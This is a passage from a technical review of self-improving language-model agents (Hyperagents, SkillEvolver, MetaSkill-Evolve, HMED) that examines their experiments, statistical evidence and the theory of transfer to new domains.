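Even in coding, the assumption holds for only part of self-improvement. A benchmark task describes the change to make, so the score measures how well an agent carries out a request. To improve itself, an agent also has to work out from its failures what to change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the fixed prompt guides that diagnosis. People wrote it with coding in mind, and the agents can't edit it.

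### How hyperagents work

*Hyperagents* (Zhang et al.) removes the fixed prompt and leaves the diagnosis to an editable meta agent. A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains a task agent and a meta agent. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including its own code. The initial task agent makes one call to a base model and returns the reply. The initial meta agent has tools for running commands and editing files, and a one-sentence prompt to modify any part of the code.

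Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. If $\alpha_i$ is an agent's score, $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and $n_i$ is the number of working offspring the agent already has, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\bar\alpha)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

An agent's chance of selection is proportional to this weight. If $\bar\alpha$ is 0.6, an agent that scores 0.7 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.15, and one that scores 0.4 and has no offspring gets 0.12, so the second is almost as likely to become a parent. When a run covers several domains, $\alpha_i$ is the average score across them.

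The parent's meta agent then modifies a copy of the program. It has access to the earlier agents and their results, and it may change how the task agent works, how the meta agent makes the next change, or both.

The system tests each new hyperagent in stages to avoid running the full evaluation on hopeless candidates. For paper review, the hyperagent judges 10 papers and continues to the full set of 100 only if it gets at least one right. For robotics, it has three tries at the training task and gets three more if at least one scores above zero. The main experiment covers both domains in the same run, and an agent that fails the first stage in either domain scores zero on all the remaining tasks in both. The system adds the new hyperagent to the archive if its program runs, whatever its score. A run of 100 iterations uses about 84 million tokens (the units of text that language models process),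 including 33 million for self-modification.

Hyperagents can edit the prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling and control flow of both parts, as well as how they interpret the base model's replies and how often they call it. They can't edit the base model, the tasks, the evaluator or the number of iterations, and they can edit the rule for choosing parents only in one side experiment. Each iteration has a time limit.

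Other researchers had already made the improvement procedure editable. Ren and colleagues describe Gödel Agent, which modifies its own code while running, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places it in the same class as hyperagents. Hyperagents combine this kind of editing with the archive from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Results on paper review, robotics and coding

In the paper-review domain, the agent reads the full text of a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. Its score is its accuracy on 100 test papers. In the robotics domain, the agent writes a reward function, which a separate program uses to train a simulated four-legged robot. The training task is to make the robot walk forward, and the test task is to get its torso as high as possible, which requires jumping.

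Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 iterations. The table gives the median test score, with the 95% interval in brackets. "Customised" means that people rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed prompt for these domains:

| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, meta agent frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
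| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing human-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The intervals come from repeatedly drawing five results at random from the five runs, with repeats allowed, and taking the median each time. With so few runs, each interval extends from the worst run to the best. Either one becomes the median when it is drawn at least three times, which happens in about 6% of draws, so trimming 2.5% from each end doesn't remove it. The table therefore shows that in both domains, the worst hyperagent run beat the best run of each restricted version and of the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

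Hyperagents have a higher median than the customised version in both domains, but the ranges overlap and the differences aren't statistically significant. The result still counts in favour of hyperagents, since they did about as well without anyone adapting the prompt to paper review or robotics.

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review overstates how much the agents learned about judging papers. The initial agent scored zero because its replies weren't in the required format. In one run, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so a correctly formatted agent could score about 0.5 without reading anything. Better judgement accounts for only the remaining 0.2. The existing human-written reviewer scored 0.630, which is within the range of the hyperagent runs.

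The robotics scores are close together, but they reflect different behaviour. A reward function that simply rewards height produces a robot that stands as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. This is exactly the median score of the customised Darwin Gödel Machine, and the best run of each restricted version also reached it, which suggests that these systems found the same solution. Hyperagents almost always wrote reward functions that made the robot jump.

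Zhang and colleagues tested coding on Polyglot with the same settings as for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On the full benchmark, Hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267 (0.231–0.280), while the Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 0.142 to 0.307. The starting scores differ, so the final scores aren't directly comparable, but the gains are similar. An editable meta agent therefore had no clear advantage in coding, the domain for which people had designed the fixed prompt.

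### The transfer test

The frozen-meta-agent result suggests that the meta agents improved, but perhaps only at working on paper review and robotics. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a third domain, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. The agent receives a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, and awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of its grades that match human experts' grades.

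They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, chosen for the success of its descendants and not for its own score. If $D_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s descendants and $d(i,j)$ is the number of generations between $i$ and $j$, the measure is

$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{j \in D_i} (\alpha_j - \alpha_i)\, 0.6^{\,d(i,j)}$$

For example, suppose an agent scores 0.2 and has two children that score 0.5 and 0.1, and one grandchild that scores 0.6. The children contribute 0.18 and −0.06, the grandchild contributes 0.144, and the average is 0.088. Distant descendants count for less because the original agent had less to do with their success. Only agents with at least three descendants were eligible.

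Each chosen meta agent then had 50 iterations to produce better task agents for grading. It could not change itself during this time, so the test measures the improvement procedure it had already learned. Zhang and colleagues call the measure improvement@k, or imp@k. If a meta agent $M$ starts from task agent $A$ and produces up to $k$ new ones, and $A^*$ is the one with the highest validation score, then

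$$\text{imp@}k = S_{\text{test}}(A^*) - S_{\text{test}}(A)$$

where $S_{\text{test}}$ is the score on held-out test tasks. Choosing $A^*$ by its validation score prevents a lucky test result from deciding the choice.

They ran the test with the whole hyperagent, with only its meta agent, with only its task agent, and with neither. In the partial versions, the missing half came from the initial program. The table gives imp@50 for each run:

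| Transferred part | Five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. The evolved meta agents did well in every run, even when they started from the initial task agent. The evolved task agents helped the initial meta agent little in four runs out of five. In the other run, the score rose by 0.56, more than the lowest result with an evolved meta agent, so the initial meta agent could sometimes succeed from a favourable starting point.

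This tests an improvement procedure much more directly than moving a finished agent to a new domain, as Hu and colleagues did, because the transferred agents initially scored about zero on grading and only their improvement from there counted.

The separation between the two halves may not be perfect. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed each half by going through the agent's edit history file by file and removing edits to the other half. Edits to shared files, such as new tools that both halves can use, don't clearly belong to either.

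Zhang and colleagues also ran the test with agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine, which had done well on paper review and robotics. The median imp@50 was 0.0, and the best of the five runs reached only 0.010. The researchers conclude that those agents had depended on the customised prompt. They don't report a version with a prompt customised for grading, so the comparison doesn't show how hyperagents would perform against the older system if a person had spent some time adapting it.

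### The tools that the agents built

The evolved meta agents differed from the initial one mainly in how they used past results. Zhang and colleagues describe the early changes as blind modification. The initial program had the location of the earlier evaluation results, but its one-sentence prompt included only the code's location. During the runs, meta agents added code that reads the results, calculates success rates, and puts a summary in the prompt for the next change.

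One agent built a performance tracker that saves every generation's score and calculates the trend by comparing the average of the last five scores with the average of the five before. Agents also built a memory, a file of dated notes that later generations can read. According to the notes on paper review in one run, generation 55 had an accuracy of 63% but was too harsh, accepting only a quarter of the papers. Generation 64 was more balanced, at 61%. By generation 66, accuracy had fallen to 52% because the agent accepted 94% of papers, the result of an overcorrection in generation 65, according to the notes. The plan for the next version was to combine generation 55's critical reasoning with generation 64's balance, using explicit grounds for rejection.

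Such notes can contain mistakes. The memory file lists 53% as generation 64's acceptance rate, while another summary lists it as the rejection rate. Only an acceptance rate of 53% is consistent with the other figures.

Some agents also checked for predictions that had collapsed into a single label. In one case, accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after such a check led to a correction. Others adjusted their advice to the number of iterations left, recommending fundamental changes early in a run and cautious ones near the end.

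These additions resemble what Liu and van der Schaar had asked for. They argued that self-improving agents should take over from their designers the work of assessing their own abilities, planning what to learn, and evaluating how the learning went. The performance tracker and the memory help with assessment and evaluation, and the advice about remaining iterations is a simple form of planning.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to general tools of this kind. The explanation is plausible, since a file of notes is as useful for grading as for paper review, but they base it on reading the agents' code. They report no test of a transferred meta agent with the memory or the tracker removed, so it isn't clear which tools mattered.

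### How strong is the transfer result?

Zhang and colleagues report that the transferred hyperagents improved significantly more than the initial one, with $p < 0.05$ on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results. They don't state which form of the test they used, and the choice matters with only five pairs. If there were no real effect, each difference would be equally likely to favour either side, which gives $2^5 = 32$ equally likely patterns. Two of these are as extreme as five wins out of five, so an exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below $2/32 = 0.0625$. A value below 0.05 requires either a one-sided test, with a minimum of 0.031, or an approximation designed for larger samples, which gives about 0.043.

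A paired test is also a poor fit for this experiment because a run that starts from the initial program has no natural partner among the transferred agents, so a test for two separate groups suits the data better. There are 252 ways to divide ten results into two groups of five, and in only two of them does every result in one group beat every result in the other. The observed results separate this way, with a lowest score of 0.54 after transfer and a highest of 0.13 without it, so the exact two-sided p-value is $2/252$, or about 0.008. The same calculation applies to the significant differences on paper review and robotics, so chance is an unlikely explanation for these results, even with so few runs.

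The baseline is a bigger concern. As in paper review, the initial task agent scored zero on grading because its replies were in the wrong format. Giving every solution the same common grade would have scored much higher. The initial meta agent's prompt didn't direct it to the results, so it had little chance of finding the problem, and in four runs out of five it made almost no progress in 50 iterations. In effect, the experiment compares a procedure that uses feedback with one that mostly doesn't.

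Adding one sentence to the initial prompt, telling the meta agent to read the evaluation results and fix what went wrong, might have closed much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing this. As with Meta-TTL, the learned procedure clearly beats a minimal one, but a competent human-written procedure would be harder to beat.

The final scores suggest that the agents learned more than the format. The transferred hyperagents scored a median of 0.630, close to the 0.670 that ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by people, scored on the same test tasks. Determining how much of the 0.630 came from better grading would require the score of a plain but correctly formatted prompt, which is missing. Transfer may also mostly make improvement faster, because hyperagents that started from the initial program reached 0.610 in a longer experiment that let them edit their meta agents.

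Mathematics grading is the only target domain, and it is similar to paper review. In both, an agent reads a technical document, judges its quality and picks one of a few labels. A tool that warns when one label dominates works unchanged in either domain. Grading was not among the training tasks, but a meta agent that had learned only how to improve agents that judge documents could still do well on it. Training on paper review alone and then testing on a domain such as robotics would be a harder test.

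## How can one tell whether a revision made the procedure better?

The imp@k measure in *Hyperagents* tests a finished improvement procedure on a new domain. A system that revises its procedure during a run has to evaluate each revision sooner, because it must keep or drop that revision before making the next. It can look at the branch that follows, meaning the series of agents that the revised procedure produces, but a branch can end well either because the procedure was good or because the branch started from a good state.

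Suppose a revised procedure takes an agent from 60% to 70% on a set of validation tasks. If the old procedure would have taken the same agent to 75%, the revision made the result 5 points worse, even though the agent improved. Now suppose an agent on another branch drops from 85% to 84% under the revised procedure. If it would have dropped to 80% under the old one, the revision helped by 4 points.

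Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Revision Consequences*, treat a branch's outcome as a function of its starting state $x$ and the procedure $m$ that guides it. They argue that collecting more branches doesn't separate their effects, because each branch starts from a different state. Assigning procedures to starting states at random would help, since good and bad starts would then average out, but searches usually put most of their effort into promising branches.

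### SkillEvolver: a fixed procedure that revises skills

A skill is a short document of instructions, often with scripts attached, that an agent loads when needed. Skills are part of the agent configuration, and papers on skills call the improvement procedure a meta-skill.

*SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed meta-skill written by people, so the system only has to judge skills. An agent following the meta-skill first sends four fresh agents to try a training task, each with a different written strategy. It compares the successful attempts with the failed ones and writes a skill based on the differences. Another agent, which hasn't seen the first one's reasoning, audits the skill for faults such as filenames copied from the training task. In the next round, four new agents try the task with the skill installed, and their failures guide a patch.

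Testing a skill on fresh agents can reveal faults that its author would miss. One skill for planning household activities had correct instructions, but agents never loaded it because its description didn't prompt them to. Rewriting only the description raised the success rate from zero to 100%.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the base model, the agents solved 56.9% of 83 test tasks after two rounds, compared with 48.2% after one round, 43.6% with skills written by people, and 29.9% with no skill. The learned skills did better than the human-written ones on 24 tasks, tied on 38 and did worse on 21. One learned skill, which came from practice on a medical form, was to leave a field empty if the case description didn't mention it. This hurt performance on a court form where some unmentioned fields had to be marked "no". Agents failed all five attempts with the skill but had succeeded in all four without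 it.

One can test a skill fairly directly by installing it and counting successes, but the effects of a revised procedure appear only in the skills it produces later.

### MetaSkill-Evolve: learning from branch results

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lets the system revise both the skill and, less often, the procedure for improving it. The procedure consists of five documents, one for each step: diagnosing a failure, choosing which past attempts to consult, deciding how many new versions of the skill to try, proposing an edit, and carrying it out.

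In the fast loop, the system runs an agent on some training tasks, takes its worst failure and follows these five steps to produce between one and three new skills. It scores each on validation tasks and keeps the ones that beat their parent as candidates for further work. After every two iterations, the slow loop calculates the average gain of the branch's recent descendants $\mathcal{H}$:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{H}} \Delta U_u$$

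Here $\Delta U_u$ is the validation score of descendant $u$ minus that of its parent. Wang and colleagues call this average "meta-productivity". The system writes up the average, along with the recent diagnoses and outcomes, as a failed task. It then applies the same five steps to rewrite its own five documents. It starts using the new documents without comparing them with the old ones.

Meta-productivity measures whether a branch is still improving, so it is useful for choosing which branch to extend. It is less useful for judging the procedure, because a poor skill has more room to improve than a good one. The same procedure can therefore look productive early in a run and unproductive later.

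The table gives accuracy on held-out tasks with Gemma-4 31B as the base model. OfficeQA tests reasoning over documents, and SealQA tests question answering with web search. The last row comes from a separate experiment on how often to revise the procedure, and it used six iterations instead of five:

| Condition | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.78 | 29.17 | 92.31 |
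| Fixed skill | 36.09 | 29.41 | 90.38 |
| Skill evolves, procedure fixed | 48.94 | 37.21 | 92.31 |
| Both evolve | 55.32 | 45.26 | 94.23 |
| Both evolve, one more iteration | 48.94 | 44.14 | 90.38 |

In the main experiment, revising the procedure added 6.4 points on OfficeQA, 8.1 on SealQA and 1.9 on ALFWorld. The ALFWorld scores are consistent with a test set of 52 tasks, so the gain on that benchmark was a single task. After one more iteration and one more revision of the procedure, the OfficeQA gain disappeared, but most of the SealQA gain remained. Each condition has only one score, so it is hard to tell whether the extra revision did harm or the first result was lucky.

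The full system also searches more widely than the version with a fixed procedure, which may account for some of the gain. Wang and colleagues report that the full system tries up to three new skills per iteration and can consult other branches, while the fixed-procedure version tries one without access to them.

### HMED: running both procedures from the same state

Feng and colleagues propose a more direct test, which they call Hindsight Meta-Experience Distillation, or HMED. Their idea is to return to an earlier point in the search and run it again with the old procedure and with the revised one. The method works as follows:

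1. The system proposes a change to the procedure and links it to a completed episode of skill search. For example, a search may have failed because none of its proposed instructions covered the type of task at hand.
2. It restores the state in which that episode began, including the skill library and the history available at the time. This is the source state. It also picks one further state, the coverage state, to check whether the change helps elsewhere.
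3. From each state, it runs a short skill search with the old procedure $m$ and another with the revised procedure $m'$.
4. It compares the gains and adopts the revision if the average difference is above zero.
5. It writes a record of the episode, the revision, the changes in the search and the resulting skills. Later revisions draw on this record even if the system rejected the change.

If $S(x,m)$ is the search that procedure $m$ carries out from state $x$, and $g$ measures how far the best score so far rises above the starting score, the matched difference at $x$ is

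$$\Delta(x) = g\big(S(x,m')\big) - g\big(S(x,m)\big)$$

The system averages this over the set of starting states $\mathcal{X}$:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \Delta(x)$$

For the agent that went from 60% to 70%, the branch result is +10 points and the matched difference is −5. *RoleFlow* (2026) uses a similar comparison to train teams of agents. It runs a team from the same state with and without a change to the team's structure, and credits the change with the difference in reward.

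A matched start removes differences between states, but chance still affects both searches. The revision may also do better at the source state than elsewhere, because the system wrote it to fix what went wrong there. The coverage state provides some protection against this bias, but a large enough gain at the source state can outweigh a loss at the coverage state.

### One task decides the first comparison

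Feng and colleagues describe one run in detail, with DeepSeek-v4-Flash as the base model on ALFWorld. Each search had two steps. These are the results of the first comparison:

| Starting state | Procedure | Score at start | Best score after steps 1 and 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Old | 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0 |
| Source | Revised | 0.80 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Coverage | Old | 0.84 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0 |
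| Coverage | Revised | 0.84 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0 |

The matched difference is 0.04 at the source state and 0 at the coverage state, so the average is 0.02, and the system adopted the revision.

All the scores in this run are multiples of 0.04, which fits a validation set of 25 tasks. The best skill therefore solved 21 tasks under the revised procedure and 20 under the old one. If the agent had failed one more task under the revised procedure, the two would have tied and the old procedure would have stayed in place. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of solving each of 25 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of two tasks. Actual scores probably vary less, because agents solve some tasks almost every time, but a one-task lead from a single run could easily be luck.

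The next revision may also have drawn on this result. It added a rule for when the previous round produced exactly one successful skill with a gain of 0.05 or less. Feng and colleagues confirm that the model's input included the record of the first comparison, but they don't claim that the record led to the rule. If it did, the system based a general rule on one task.

That second revision won at both states, by 0.06 and 0.02, and the system adopted it. It rejected the next two. The record of the third comparison lists gains of 0.06 and 0.02 at the coverage state, but the scores beside them imply 0.12 and 0.06. The average difference is zero with the listed gains and −0.01 with the implied ones, so the revision fails either way.

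### When branch results and matched comparisons disagree

Feng and colleagues checked how often the two kinds of evidence point the same way, using Qwen3-32B as the base model. They counted whether the original branch result and the matched difference had the same sign:

| Benchmark | Same sign | Opposite signs | Tied or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| ScienceWorld | 6 | 18 | 12 |

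Excluding ties, judging revisions by their branches and judging them by matched comparisons gave different results in 15 of 33 cases on ALFWorld and in 18 of 24 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. A system would therefore often make different choices depending on which method it used.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which signal is right. Some disagreement follows from the definitions, because a branch can gain even when the revision makes it gain less than it otherwise would have. Noise in either measure would also produce disagreement. One could test this by repeating the matched comparisons many times from fresh starting states and checking which of the original signals better predicted the results. Feng and colleagues report no such test.

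The adoption rule accepts revisions that win only by chance. About a third of the comparisons ended in ties. If no revision had any effect and ties were just as common, the revised procedure would still win half of the remaining comparisons, so the system would adopt about a third of all revisions.

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how well common selection rules pick the better of two skills on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Scoring each skill with one run per task picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin flip. The pool contained skills that helped, so the difficulty was in recognising them. Procedures are probably harder to judge than skills, because the search that turns a procedure into skills adds its own variation.

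One remedy is to require stronger evidence before adopting a change. *SGM* (2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, replaces the proof Schmidhuber required with a statistical test against the current version. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) addresses a problem with repeating such tests. If each of 20 useless revisions has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A very strict test rejects useful revisions too, so *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) limits the expected share of accepted changes that are harmful instead of trying to prevent every mistake.

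### The value of keeping records

HMED had the highest average score on all three benchmarks with both base models, leading MetaSkill-Evolve by 1.7 to 6.4 points. If the two methods were equally good, HMED would win all six comparisons about one time in 64. The largest lead was on a biomedical benchmark where DeepSeek-v4-Flash was both the agent and the judge, so that result depends on how reliably the model grades its own work.

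Feng and colleagues then removed parts of HMED and tested each version on ALFWorld with Qwen3-32B. They don't give the number of test tasks, but most of the scores fit 134:

| Version | Success rate | Tasks out of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| Full HMED | 54.11 | 72.5 |
| Records contain only outcomes | 51.49 | 69 |
| No feedback to later revisions | 49.25 | 66 |
| Revisions not linked to an episode | 47.76 | 64 |
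| MetaSkill-Evolve | 51.49 | 69 |
| SkillEvolver | 49.25 | 66 |

Without feedback, the system still ran matched comparisons and used them to accept or reject revisions, but later revisions couldn't draw on the results. This lowered the score by 4.86 points, or 6.5 tasks. Feng and colleagues conclude that the records matter both for selecting revisions and as lessons for later ones.

The same result casts doubt on matched comparison as a way of selecting revisions. The version without feedback scored 2.2 points below MetaSkill-Evolve, which learns from branches, and only equalled SkillEvolver, whose procedure never changes. If matched comparisons identified good revisions much more reliably than branch results do, this version should have beaten MetaSkill-Evolve. But the 2.2-point gap is only three tasks, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from matched comparison.

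### A frozen procedure and an empty library

An agent at the end of a run has both a learned procedure and a library of skills, and either could explain its score. To separate them, Feng and colleagues froze the learned procedure and reset the library to its initial state. They randomly divided the ALFWorld test tasks into two halves. The agent carried out one new round of skill search on the first half, guided by the frozen procedure, and they tested the resulting skills on the second half. The table gives the success rates:

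| Method | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 41.05 | 68.65 |
| Fixed skill | 43.28 | 70.15 |
| SkillEvolver | 42.54 | 73.13 |
| MetaSkill-Evolve | 49.25 | 76.12 |
| HMED | 50.41 | 76.67 |

HMED leads MetaSkill-Evolve by 1.16 points with Qwen3-32B and 0.55 with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Most of these scores fit a test on 67 tasks, half of the 134, so the leads amount to about 0.8 and 0.4 of a task per run. Over three runs, that is about two extra successes in 201 attempts with Qwen3-32B and one with DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

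Three runs are clearly too few to distinguish the two methods when the margins are this small. Zeng and colleagues estimated how many independent runs per method are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference. On ALFWorld, a difference of 3.4 points takes about 19 runs. The number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so 1.2 points would take about 150 runs, and 0.55 points would take over 700. Their agents and methods were different, so these figures are only a rough guide.

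HMED's lead was also larger before the reset, at 2.6 points with Qwen3-32B and 4.1 with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Part of that lead may have come from the skills it had accumulated, but the two experiments also used different test tasks and amounts of search, which could explain the difference.

The reset provides some evidence that a learned procedure can be useful without its old skills. When both started with the same initial library, MetaSkill-Evolve scored 6.7 points higher than SkillEvolver with one model and 3.0 points higher with the other, differences of about 4.5 and 2 tasks. The sample is small, and all the tasks were household chores of the kind used to train the procedures.

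### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test starts both procedures from the same states, and it needs more than two of them. Suppose the true benefit of a revision varies between states with variance $\omega^2$, and chance adds variance $v$ to the gain from each search. With $n$ starting states and $r$ searches per procedure at each state, the average matched difference has variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar\Delta) = \frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{2v}{nr}$$

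If both standard deviations are 0.04, or one task in 25, then running one search per procedure from each of two states gives a standard error of about 0.05, more than twice the average difference that led to the first adoption. Running ten searches per procedure from each state reduces the error to 0.03. Spreading the same 40 searches over 20 states reduces it to about 0.015, so in this example adding new starting states reduces the error more than repeating searches from the same ones.

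To support claims about a method such as HMED, researchers also need to repeat the whole learning process, because a single run may produce an unusually good procedure by chance. Testing that procedure many times would measure its quality precisely but wouldn't show how often the method produces one as good.

A fair comparison also requires giving both procedures the same amount of computation. HMED gives them the same number of search steps, but a procedure can vary how many new skills it tries at each step. If three equally good skills have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.04, the highest of the three scores is on average about 0.034 above the score of a single skill. A revised procedure could therefore score higher by trying more skills, without improving any of them. *Skill$^{\infty}$* (2026) sets a budget for each search and scores a procedure by its average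 gain on skill-optimisation tasks from several domains.

The comparison between whole methods should include the computation used to test revisions. Each HMED comparison involves four searches of up to two steps. If every step scores at least one new skill on 25 tasks, a full comparison takes at least 200 attempts. Feng and colleagues don't report the total computation for each method. A fair comparison would give MetaSkill-Evolve the same total number of attempts, though extra search doesn't always help. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with less frequent revisions, accuracy on OfficeQA fell from 48.9% to 39.8% as the number of iterations rose from 6 to 24.

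The test should also reset the skill library, use tasks that neither procedure has seen, and keep the evaluator fixed. *FreeEvolve* (2026) includes another useful control, a procedure that a language model rewrote without seeing any results. If that version did as well as the learned one, the gain would come from a more detailed prompt and not from experience.

A test like this can show that a revised procedure writes better skills, but not that it is better at revising itself. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, treat these as separate claims that require separate comparisons. To test the second claim, researchers could have the old and revised procedures each propose the next revision from the same starting point, then compare the skills the two resulting procedures produce.

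## When does a learned procedure work in domains it was not trained on?

A matched comparison can show which of two procedures is better on the tasks tested. Whether the better procedure also works on other tasks depends on how much those tasks differ from the training tasks and on what they have in common with them.

### Four kinds of change

The smallest change is a new instance of a familiar task, such as another booking at the same airline. A new domain within the same benchmark, such as telecom after airline bookings, is a larger change because the agent needs different knowledge. A new kind of work, such as grading proofs after training on robotics tasks, also changes the actions and the standard of success. The base model can change too, with or without a change in task.

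In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between fields of machine-learning research. They built DiscoGen, a program that generates research tasks for language agents, such as inventing a loss function for image classifiers. The agent revises its algorithm after each experiment, so its prompt serves as a procedure for improving algorithms. They tuned this prompt on different numbers of random tasks and also tested it in fields left out of the tuning.

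The table puts this result alongside those of the other language-agent experiments:

| Change | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | Meta-TTL | Lou and colleagues report W-AUC 10% to 12% above the best baseline on websites and in customer service |
| New instance | HMED | With its skills reset, less than one task per run ahead of MetaSkill-Evolve |
| New domain, same set-up | Meta-TTL | 5% to 27% above the best baseline |
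| New domain, same set-up | LaMer | 14 and 23 points above ordinary reinforcement learning on two held-out chores |
| New domain, same set-up | STOP | Better than the first improver on five other programming tasks |
| New domain, same set-up | DiscoGen prompts | Goldie and colleagues found that tuning on more tasks gave better results in held-out fields |
| New kind of work | Hyperagents | From paper review and robotics to mathematics grading, a median gain of 0.63, against 0 for the initial program |
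| New base model | Meta-TTL | With Qwen3-8B, about twice the score of an agent that never changed |
| New base model | Learning to Self-Evolve | The trained editor raised a specialised database model from 57.7% to 64.4% |

These figures don't show how quickly the benefit fades with distance from the training domain, because most of the experiments used different baselines. Meta-TTL allows a rough comparison. On WebArena-Lite, its lead over the best baseline fell from 12% for new tasks on familiar websites to 5% on new websites. In customer service, it stayed at about 11% when the agent moved to telecom.

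Hyperagents show the largest gain in the domain furthest from their training. However, their baseline is weak and grading is similar to paper review, so there is very limited evidence about whether learned procedures work on new kinds of tasks.

### No procedure wins on every problem

Andrychowicz and colleagues took their "no free lunch" argument from a theorem by Wolpert and Macready (1997). It covers procedures that look for a high score among a finite set of options and never test the same option twice. For any two such procedures $a_1$ and $a_2$,

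$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here $f$ is a problem, a rule that gives each option a score, and $d$ is the list of scores from the first $m$ tests. The sum is over every possible $f$, so any given list of scores is equally common under both procedures, and neither is better on average.

Suppose each of three boxes may or may not hold a prize, which gives eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and wants to find at least one prize. Searcher A opens box 1 and then box 2. Searcher B has practised on arrangements in which boxes 1 and 2 are always alike, so after finding box 1 empty, B skips box 2 and opens box 3. The table gives the number of arrangements in which each of them finds a prize:

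| Arrangements | Searcher A | Searcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes 1 and 2 alike (4) | 2 | 3 |
| Boxes 1 and 2 different (4) | 4 | 3 |
| All (8) | 6 | 6 |

B's practice helps in one arrangement of the familiar kind and hurts in one of the other kind.

The theorem means that a procedure's advantage in a new domain has to come from structure that the domain shares with the training tasks. It still allows for a procedure that works on most problems people care about, since those are a tiny and unusual part of all possible problems.

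For an improvement procedure, that structure includes how a task behaves across repeated attempts, which can differ between tasks on the same subject. For example, Meta-TTL's text-adventure prompts began with commands that had earned points before. This works because the game always restarts in the same state. In a game that moved its treasure at every restart, repeating those commands could waste most of an attempt.

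### What more training tasks can guarantee

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) analyses a learner that uses many related tasks to choose its inductive bias, which here is the set of solutions it will consider. The set must be large enough to contain a good solution but small enough for the learner to find one from limited data. Baxter proved that, under certain restrictions, a set that works well on enough training tasks will also work well on new tasks from the same environment.

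An earlier paper by Baxter, *Learning Model Bias*, gives a simple formula for the savings. If a learner studies $n$ suitable tasks together, the number of examples it needs for each task is at most of the order of

$$a + \frac{b}{n}$$

Roughly, $a$ is the number of examples needed to learn a task once the right bias is in place, and $b$ is the number needed to learn the bias, spread across all the tasks. If $a$ is 20 and $b$ is 1,000, then, ignoring constant factors, a single task needs 1,020 examples, ten tasks need 120 each, and 100 tasks need 30 each. Beyond that, extra tasks save little, because the learner still needs about 20 examples for each one.

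In Baxter's model, an environment is a collection of tasks with a fixed probability of meeting each one. Training tasks and new tasks are both drawn at random from it. An unseen domain breaks this assumption because its tasks had no chance of appearing in training. If all the training tasks are text adventures, the model's guarantee can cover other text adventures but not an airline's help desk, however many games the learner has played.

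Researchers could restore the assumption by drawing whole domains at random from a wide population. The sample size would then be the number of domains, which is very small in language-agent experiments. Meta-TTL trained on two or three domains per benchmark, and the hyperagents in the transfer test had trained on two. Researchers also chose these domains by hand, and adding more in the same way wouldn't satisfy the theorem.

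Generating tasks automatically doesn't solve this problem by itself, as DiscoGen shows. A research field in DiscoGen has $m$ replaceable parts of an algorithm, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the underlying code. With two kinds of starting code and three measures of success, the number of possible tasks is

$$N = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot b \cdot (2^m - 1)\,(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

The last factor is the number of ways to assign each dataset to training, testing or neither, with at least one for training and one for testing. A field with four parts, five datasets and one version of the code has 16,200 tasks. DiscoGen's total of about 100 billion tasks comes from such combinations, many of which differ only slightly.

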